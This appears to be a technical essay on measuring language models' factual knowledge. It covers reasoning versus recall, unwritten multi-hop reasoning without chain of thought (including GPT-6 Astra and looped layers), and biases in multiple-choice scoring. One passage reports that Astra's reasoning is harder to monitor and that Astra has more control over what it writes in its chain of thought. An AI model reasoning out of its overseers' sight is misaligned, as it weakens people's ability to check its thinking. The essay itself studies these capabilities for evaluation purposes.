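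Keeping only the texts that state facts and contain no factual errors would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But a tester can't use this selection to measure parametric knowledge, because checking the facts relies on web search.

### Stored facts and missing facts

If reasoning helps by reaching stored facts, it should do little for facts a model never stored. Calderon and colleagues could check this because they had measured storage separately from recall. In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had stored but didn't recall when it answered directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

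Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reverse the order of the source text, compared with 12 on direct questions. The models trained to reason also answered more questions correctly nearly every time, whereas wider guessing would have made them less consistent.

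Strong models had stored most of these facts (95–98% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5). Results are quite different for obscure facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, wrote questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked each in Arabic and English. They count a fact as known if at least six of eight answers are correct, and as unknown if at most one is. Thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. More than three quarters remained unknown in both languages.

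Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the unknown facts are mostly missing from the model, partly because the right answer to most of them never appeared in eight attempts. But eight attempts are too few to establish this, since Gekhman and colleagues found answers that seldom appear in 100 attempts without reasoning. A 12-billion-parameter model probably still lacks many of these facts altogether, and reasoning could not help it recall those.

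### Training a model to recall

Developers mostly train reasoning models on mathematics and code, so the models may not have learned to reason well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt first measured how much the models' existing reasoning helps by blocking it with an empty reasoning section. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. These gains may be somewhat inflated, since an empty reasoning section is unusual for a model that normally reasons.

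Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models. On mathematics, it lowered the scores of three of the four, which fits the idea that their training had already taught them to reason well in that subject.

They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model tried each question several times, and training made the attempts with correct answers more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning. On new questions, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, wasn't statistically significant.

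The reasoning didn't look much better after training. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." This suggests that part of the improvement was in direct recall. Separate work has shown that reinforcement learning can improve recall without any reasoning.

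Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer factual questions immediately, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the training couldn't simply teach the answers. Accuracy before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
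|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain across the table is about 27%. Prompting the untrained models to use chain of thought helped less, and not on every test. SimpleQA is the exception, probably because these models so rarely answer its questions correctly that training has almost nothing to reward.

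Yang and colleagues also computed pass@k with up to 256 attempts. The trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained ones did in 16 to 32, but by $k = 256$ the gap had narrowed substantially. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already produce. But for questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model's first choice was correct 6–13% of the time.

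Some of the gain on Natural Questions may come from learning what kind of answer the dataset expects, as GPT-3 seems to have done from solved examples. But ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers should teach this too, and it left Llama's score at 29.5%. Whatever the cause, a no-CoT score can rise by 16 points on facts that the training never covered.

### Why multiple-choice tests show smaller gains

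These gains are much larger than the 1.56 points that GPT-4o gained from CoT on MMLU's knowledge subjects. One candidate explanation is that MMLU left GPT-4o little room to improve. To allow for this, one can divide each gain by the share of questions that the model got wrong without reasoning:

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | GPT-4o | 85.6 | 87.1 | 11% |
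| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.6 | 27.9 | 9% |
| EntityQuestions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 56.9 | 21% |
| Natural Questions | gpt-oss-20b | 24.6 | 30.7 | 8% |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 60.1 | 27% |

On this measure, MMLU no longer looks unusual. But without the statistics and Moral Scenarios questions, GPT-4o gained only 0.14 points on MMLU, or about 1% of its errors, so limited room to improve can't be the whole explanation. The MMLU-Pro results also weaken that explanation, because GPT-4o gained only about 1 point on the questions without an equals sign, even though the test is harder.

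The facts tested in MMLU may also be better known, so models can recall them without help, but this too is at most part of the answer. Calderon and colleagues found smaller gains for popular facts than for rare ones, but Gemini 3 Pro still gained 11.3 points on popular facts.

The age of the models probably matters more. GPT-4o had no training in long reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues found that the type of reasoning makes a difference. When they prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to get a question right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to get it right consistently. A multiple-choice test that takes one answer per question would show little benefit from that. Still, GPT-4.1, which also lacked such training, gained from CoT on their free-response questions. It recalled 66% of the facts without CoT, and CoT added another 10%,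 before subtracting any facts it lost. That is far more than GPT-4o gained on MMLU's factual subjects.

If the difficulty lies in getting from the question to the stored answer, including the answer in a list of options may remove most of that difficulty, with or without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues tested the same facts in free-response and multiple-choice formats, and found that models could recognise answers they often failed to produce. In free-response form, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. With four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

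Even a small part of an answer can help a model recall the rest. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, excluding questions with one-token answers. A random first token made the models less accurate. The cue gives away part of the answer, so some of the corrected answers may be guesses. But the models could also answer most of the same questions by reasoning, without any cue. Cues and reasoning therefore seem to fix many of the same failures, and a model that already has the cue has less to gain from reasoning.

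The answer options are probably the largest factor, with the age of the models second, but none of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would ask a current model for the same facts with and without options, and with thinking on and off. Calderon and colleagues collected answers in all four conditions, but they mainly analyzed the effect of thinking on the free-response questions.

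## Does forbidding written reasoning leave only recall?

Recent models can still combine two or more facts, or do a short calculation, before they write their first token. A no-CoT score therefore measures recall plus whatever unwritten reasoning the model can do. The contribution from unwritten reasoning used to be small. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models without CoT on questions that chain two facts. GPT-4 got 9.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can sometimes chain four or five facts.

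### Two facts before the first token

One of Greenblatt's examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each lookup is called a hop, and 86 is the bridge between them. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of such questions, a fact is a relation $r$ that leads from one thing to another:

$$r_0(\text{Tesla}) = 86, \qquad r_1(86) = \text{radon}, \qquad r_1(r_0(\text{Tesla})) = \text{radon}$$

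With CoT, the model can write "Tesla died at 86" and then look up element 86. Without CoT, the 86 can exist only as a pattern of activity inside the network. Suppose that a model has 60 layers, and that by layer 20 it has turned "the age at which Tesla died" into something that represents 86. The layers above can use that to look up the element, and the top layer then makes "Radon" the most probable first token. (The layer numbers are invented.)

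This works only if the model stores the second fact in a high enough layer. A fact stored in layer 10 can be used to answer "What is element 86?", because the number is in the prompt, but not the Tesla question, because the network hasn't computed the 86 by then. So a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the bridge correctly but the higher layers often didn't use it.

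The two-stage account may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* notes that it is unclear whether models work hop by hop or store some combined relations directly. If two names often appear together in the training data, a model can also link them directly, without a bridge entity.

### Making a model answer at once

The simplest way to prevent written reasoning is to forbid it in the prompt. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked for "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". But models don't always follow this instruction. A reasoning model can also write a long hidden chain of thought and then give a one-word reply that seems to comply.

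Prefilling is stricter than an instruction. The tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", so the model has to continue with the answer. Greenblatt did this with Anthropic's models, which allowed it. For models that didn't, he put "Answer:" at the end of the question, which is just another instruction.

Solved examples with bare answers also help stop models from writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt used 10 for most models and 20 for Gemini, because Gemini reasoned much less often when it had seen them. But examples can change the score for other reasons, as with GPT-3.

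The most direct method is to turn reasoning off, where the developer offers that setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with "reasoning=None", but OpenAI has no current plans to make that setting available. Outside testers have only the "low" setting, so they tell Astra not to reason and then check how many reasoning tokens the API reports for each answer. This check depends on the provider reporting tokens accurately, and it doesn't cover reasoning in the visible reply, so the reply has to be very short as well.

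Reasoning is hard to forbid in Gemini 3 Pro because it can't be turned off. Greenblatt prefilled the model's replies through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text, which would make his results too high. The unusual set-up could also have made them too low.

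Counting reasoned answers as wrong can also make a model look worse at a task than it is. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% with a plain prompt, 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, and 31.8% when the prompt included filler tokens. The model probably scored lower with filler because it reasoned more often and those answers were counted as wrong, not because it became that much worse at arithmetic.

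### From shortcuts to two-hop answers

Early tests of latent multi-hop reasoning were hard to interpret because models could sometimes answer by association. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly answer the United States simply because it associates her with that country. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues (not the team behind *Beyond Reasoning*) studied questions of this kind, removing those whose starting point and answer had probably appeared together in training data. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine two facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge between them was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year.

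Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Without chain of thought, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not with another invented fact. This shows that some latent reasoning is possible, but it may understate how much, because models seem to handle facts from fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining.

Greenblatt went back to real facts and tried to make shortcuts useless. His questions start with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. That number leads to a second fact, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1900 plus that number, and sometimes to a third, such as the day of the month on which the winner was born. Because the links are arbitrary, the starting point and the answer are unlikely to appear together in any text. He also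 chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, without filler and with filler that counted from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

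Filler helped here, as it did with single-fact questions, and nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score. A plain no-CoT prompt can evidently miss much of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions, which is worse than a steady loss of accuracy per hop would predict. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, so it kept 57% of its accuracy. If it had kept 57% again, it would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. The templates differ between question types, so this isn't a clean comparison, but we would expect a larger drop like this if a model runs out of layers.

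Greenblatt's addition tests support the same conclusion. He asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and somebody's age at death. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do them in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler. When he asked instead for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 dropped to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The new questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. Both models presumably know the names of the elements, so the sum probably becomes available too late in the network for another lookup.

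These questions grew out of Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that future models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in 128 out of 128 attempts.

When Greenblatt put a table for every hop into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two and three hops and got over 75% right on four. The tables turn the task into matching text, so it no longer tests knowledge, but the result suggests that a large part of the difficulty is retrieving the facts from the weights rather than chaining them. The choice of facts also mattered. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

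### GPT-6 Astra without chain of thought

The largest set of no-CoT results comes from a paper called "Think Fast". Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarise its tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. In September 2026, the team ran most of the tasks again on Astra. It told the model not to reason, used the "low" setting and found no reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 answers. Some of the results, in per cent:

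| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 188 | 64 | 89 |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 605 | 81 | 89 |
| A-level exams, text answers | 3,346 | 69 | 78 |
| School mathematics (GSM1k) | 1,205 | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 897 | 39 | 77 |
| Chained lookups | 1,000 | 63 | 100 |

Astra scores 89% on GPQA Diamond without written reasoning, while OpenAI reports 96.0% for it at its best reasoning effort. Written reasoning now adds only about 7 points on this test.

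Better recall could explain some of this. If Astra mainly knew more, though, one might expect similar progress on all the science and school tests. It removed 69% of GPT-5.5's errors on GPQA Diamond, 62% on competition mathematics and all of them on chained lookups, but only 42% and 29% on the two A-level sets. The big improvements are mostly on tests that need several steps. (Some A-level errors may come from faulty answer keys or marking, which would make that comparison look worse than it is.)

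GPQA has been public since 2023, so some of its questions and answers may also have been in Astra's training data. Greenblatt's work on mathematics suggests a way to look for this. He rejected several well-known competition sets because Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without CoT and did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A model should do worse on hard problems unless it has memorized the answers. On the set he used instead, Opus 4.5 scored 45%, and its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

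Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics falls as the problems take people longer, which looks reassuring by this standard. On GPQA Diamond, the team couldn't find a human solving time at which accuracy would drop to half. Memorised answers would produce that result, but a model that gets 89% right makes so few errors that any trend would be hard to see.

### Questions nobody had asked before

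New questions are a better defence against contamination. Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He told both models to give the final answer as their first token, and the API reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the prompts are versions of one question. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor is the one who gave his name to a capital city's international airport. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

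| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The chains in all four rows end with the same facts, and Einstein's birthplace is well known. Adding that one step still cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds. This is good evidence that the length of the chain, and not just the rarity of the facts, limits the model.

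The samples are small but large enough to support that conclusion. Four correct answers in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and 31 in 50 with about 48% to 74%, and these ranges don't overlap. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. A bigger limitation is that running the same prompt 50 times doesn't show how results would vary across other prompts. There are only 24 prompts, all by one person, and Subramani picked the ones he printed because he found them instructive.

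Some of the prompts may also allow a good guess. One asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra got it right every time and Sol never did. There are few very famous physicists, so a model might answer correctly without completing every step, and Subramani accepts that this could have happened with some answers. His rough summary is that Astra manages four or five hops, including one or more fairly rare facts, while Sol manages two or three. Both models failed completely on a short cipher that they had to decode from a single example.

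Chained arithmetic allows far longer tests. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Baert generated random programs in which each line updates one of several variables, and asked for a final value. Every line ended in an unfinished comment such as "b is now ...", which gave the model a place to compute the value without writing it down. Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4 before accuracy fell to 50%.

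Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long program without following every step, so he made new versions from operations that are harder to predict this way, such as swapping two variables. All the models did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. Contamination doesn't explain this lead, because random programs can't have been in the training data. The programs also involve no stored facts, so the results are evidence about unwritten reasoning in general, not about knowledge.

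### Time horizons

Researchers often sum up no-CoT results as a time horizon, the time that people need for questions that a model gets right half of the time. To estimate it, Ward and colleagues fit a curve to the model's results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + a \ln t)}}, \qquad t_{50} = e^{-b/a}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability of a correct answer to a question that takes a person time $t$, and $a$ is negative because longer questions are harder. For GPT-5.5, $t_{50}$ was about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. On a second measure, the same model reached 50% accuracy on questions that take OpenAI's older o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning.

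The estimates for Astra are much less certain. On the short-answer tasks, the point estimate was 2.5 hours and the 95% interval had no upper limit. The reason is the slope of the curve. From the formula, the times at which a model reaches 50% and 80% satisfy

$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = e^{\ln 4 / |a|}$$

and with the fitted slope of −0.276 this ratio is about 150. So the curve predicts that Astra gets 80% of one-minute questions right and still gets half of the questions that take 2.5 hours. On a curve this flat, a few different answers can move the halfway point by hours. Astra had got at least 98% right on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long questions to show where it starts to fail.

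The team tried to fix this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assuming that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate dropped to 18.7 minutes. Other assumptions about the imaginary benchmarks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One critic replied that the result depended mostly on the assumed zeros, and that Astra might well get half of some new two-hour tasks right.

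Horizons also differ widely between subjects, which a single number does not show. When each subject was fitted separately, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen, a type of number puzzle. The UK's AI Security Institute measured only mathematics and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. According to the system card, the institute warned that contamination may have inflated its estimate.

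A time horizon hardly makes sense for factual questions. Recalling when Tesla died takes seconds, and an hour of thought won't help someone who doesn't know. Accuracy on a named test is a more useful measure. The horizon estimates still support the modest conclusion that Astra can do considerably more mathematics without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could.

### Do looped layers explain the jump?

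Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, a design also called a looped transformer. A looped model sends each token through some or all of its layers more than once before producing an output. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation although the model stores weights for only 22.

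OpenAI has said little about the design. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but notes that the statement would equally fit a model with more ordinary layers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique.

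Looping could help with the problem in the Tesla example. If the link between 86 and radon sits in layer 10 but the network doesn't find the 86 until layer 20, an ordinary model has already passed the layer it needs. A looped model runs layer 10 again after it has found the 86. Subramani favours an explanation along these lines. He adds that a loop passes on the network's full internal state, whereas a written step passes on only one token at a time.

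At first sight, a factor of two in depth looks too small to explain Astra's results, but it may not be. *Think Fast* included experiments on open models, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports from them that about 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubled no-CoT time horizon. On that figure, twice the depth would give

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 2^{2.6} \approx 6$$

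times the horizon. The AI Security Institute's two estimates differ by a factor of 8.6, and Baert's by 3 to 4. However, the 1.3 comes from experiments with several confounders, and an extra loop probably adds less than the same number of new layers. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so the difference in depth between Astra and Sol could be smaller than two or even zero.

Raschka credits Astra's performance mostly to better training methods and data, with looping making a modest contribution. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor because models are more intelligent, not because of architecture changes. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture isn't behind Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain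 of thought. Like Raschka, both statements play down the architecture's role, but neither directly addresses why Astra can do so much without a chain of thought. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" isn't really an explanation, since some specific mechanism must let the network do more steps in sequence.

More speculatively, Baert suggests that Astra may share stored intermediate results between loops, so that later tokens could build on deep computations from earlier ones. The depth of computation could then grow with the length of the prompt, even if it stays limited for each token. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether Astra works this way.

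Running Astra with fewer loops on the same questions would test whether looping contributes to its gains, but only OpenAI can do that. Until it publishes such a test, looping remains a plausible partial cause. Looping could explain the large gains on chained questions, but so could better training.

### What this means for a knowledge score

The cause matters when a no-CoT score is used to measure knowledge. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. Adding loops could therefore raise a model's no-CoT score without teaching it any new facts.

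No-CoT questions that need only one fact still mainly test recall, but what multi-step questions test depends on the model. GPT-4 could seldom chain even two facts without writing out its reasoning, so its correct no-CoT answers were unlikely to involve much chaining. A correct answer from Astra could involve four or five steps that don't appear in the output. Astra beats GPT-5.5 by 25 points on GPQA Diamond when neither can write out its reasoning, but a tester would have to ask about the component facts separately to find out how much of that lead comes from knowledge.

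## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from the options?

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, by ruling out wrong options, or by spotting a cue in the options that reveals the answer. If a model scores 85% on a four-option test, luck probably accounts for about 5 of those points. Elimination and cues can account for more. Forbidding written reasoning doesn't prevent this, because models can use most of the cues without writing anything.

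### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, a quarter of the guesses will be right, so its score $p$ is

$$p = K + \frac{1-K}{4}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad K = \frac{4p-1}{3}$$

A score of 85% then means that the model knows 80% of the answers. Out of 100 questions, it knows 80, guesses on 20 and gets 5 of those right.

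Some exams apply this correction in the marking by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, and 85 right answers with 15 wrong ones give $85 - 15/3 = 80$ points. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend trying such penalties on language models and letting them abstain. Penalties are rare in human exams, partly because they make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues do not consider this a problem for language models.

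The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or has no idea. But a model that isn't sure of Australia's capital may still know that it isn't Sydney or Perth, and then it has an even chance between Canberra and Melbourne. If $g$ is the share of unknown answers that the model gets right anyway, the formula becomes

$$p = K + (1-K)\,g, \qquad K = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

The same score of 85% is then compatible with quite different amounts of knowledge:

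| On questions it doesn't know, the model | $g$ | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| always falls for a wrong option | 0 | 85% |
| guesses blindly | 1/4 | 80% |
| rules out one option, then guesses | 1/3 | 77.5% |
| rules out two options, then guesses | 1/2 | 70% |

A tester can't tell from the score alone which row applies. One way to find out is to ask the model about each option separately. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, adapted a scoring rule from educational testing. If the model accepts $n$ options, including the right one, it gets $1/n$ of a point. It gets nothing if it accepts only wrong options, and a quarter of a point if it rejects all four. This method gives credit for partial knowledge but takes four prompts per question.

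### Letters and order

Guesses aren't always blind in the other sense either, since many models prefer certain letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same position. Some of the zero-shot scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
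|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA's score ranges over 27 points, although the questions and the wording of the options are the same throughout.

A model that favours A may be biased towards the letter or towards the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label any of the four positions, barely changed it (5.1), but removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced it to 1.0. This model's bias therefore came mostly from the letters, although several other models remained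 clearly biased without them. Chain of thought lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation only slightly, from 5.5 to 4.5.

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option next to every letter once:

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{letter of option } o \text{ in order } j)$$

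*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of why averaging over rotations helps. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, the small model Phi-3-mini answers A in all four rotations, so it is right only when "heat" comes first. But "heat" gets a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the other three. Each wrong option has a high probability only in the rotation where it is labelled A, and the highest of these is 0.68. The average therefore favours "heat". A majority vote would tie, because the model picks each option once.

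Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It estimates the model's bias towards each letter from a few per cent of the questions and divides that bias out of the model's predictions on the rest, much like the calibration with "N/A" described earlier.

Newer models are still affected, but less so. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly 60 to 95%. Above that range, the models make too few errors for the bias to be detected. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that reordering the options changed Grok 4's score on one small test by more than the model's ordinary randomness did.

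The order of options that a model treats as very unlikely can still affect its answers. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling all the options on 20-option questions changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the very unlikely options still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. A preference for certain letters can't explain this, because the plausible options kept their places.

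An answer key with equal numbers of each letter removes most of the distortion in an overall score. On a test of teaching knowledge with a roughly balanced key, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the score from a single run was very close to the average of four runs, one with the right answer in each position. Individual answers remain unreliable, which matters if the tester wants to know which facts a model has.

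### Answering without the question

A model that sees only the answer options can do better than a fixed guess only if the options contain clues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested four open models this way on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. The prompts had solved examples and asked for one letter, so the models couldn't reason in writing. In 11 of 12 cases, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote the right answers on that test and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may have given the answers away.

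Memorised answer keys don't seem to explain the result. When the models saw the question with four copies of the right answer, they stayed near the baseline, although a model that remembered the correct letter could still have given it. On ARC and MMLU, they also did worse when they judged each option on its own than when they saw all four, so they were apparently comparing the options with each other.

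Chandak and colleagues tested more directly how much the options give away by training a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on held-out questions from MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, written by GPT-4 Turbo, seem to have made the right answers easier to spot. Without the training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model doesn't necessarily use all the clues in the options.

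Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't necessarily cheating. They gave 12 newer models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (a graduate-level test), and all of them scored well above chance. They then classified the strategies in 180 of the written reasoning texts on ARC and found that some were shallow. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle.

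But the models also recalled relevant facts, rejected options that were false whatever the question, and tried to work out what the question was. When they guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the original's meaning 83% of the time if they got the answer right and 9% if they got it wrong. Working out the question from the options takes knowledge of the subject. However, the researchers can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and the written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer.

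I think the distinction matters less for a knowledge score than the paper suggests. Rejecting "spiders eat grass" shows some knowledge of spiders, but not knowledge of the fact in the question.

### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Options can also help when the model sees the question. To solve $x^2 + 3x = 40$ with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, a model can try each number and stop at 5, without knowing how to solve a quadratic equation.

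Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this kind of help with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared five ways of presenting a question:

- The model sees only the options and reasons about them.
- It sees the question and the options together, then reasons.
- It sees only the question, reasons, and gives a free response.
- It reasons about the question first, then sees the options and picks one.
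- It sees a version in which "No other option is correct" replaces one of the options. This is the right answer to one in every $k$ questions, where $k$ is the number of options.

They defined exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{\text{MC}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{FT}}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{\text{MC}}$ is the accuracy when the model reasons with the options in view and $A_{\text{FT}}$ is the free-response accuracy. This is the guessing correction again. If one takes $A_{\text{FT}}$ as the share of answers the model knows, then $E$ is the multiple-choice score minus the score that knowledge and blind guessing would produce. For example, a model with 50% on free responses should get 62.5% with four options. If it gets 90%, then $E$ is 27.5 points.

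Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% could be explained by the model making a small error and then picking the option closest to its result.

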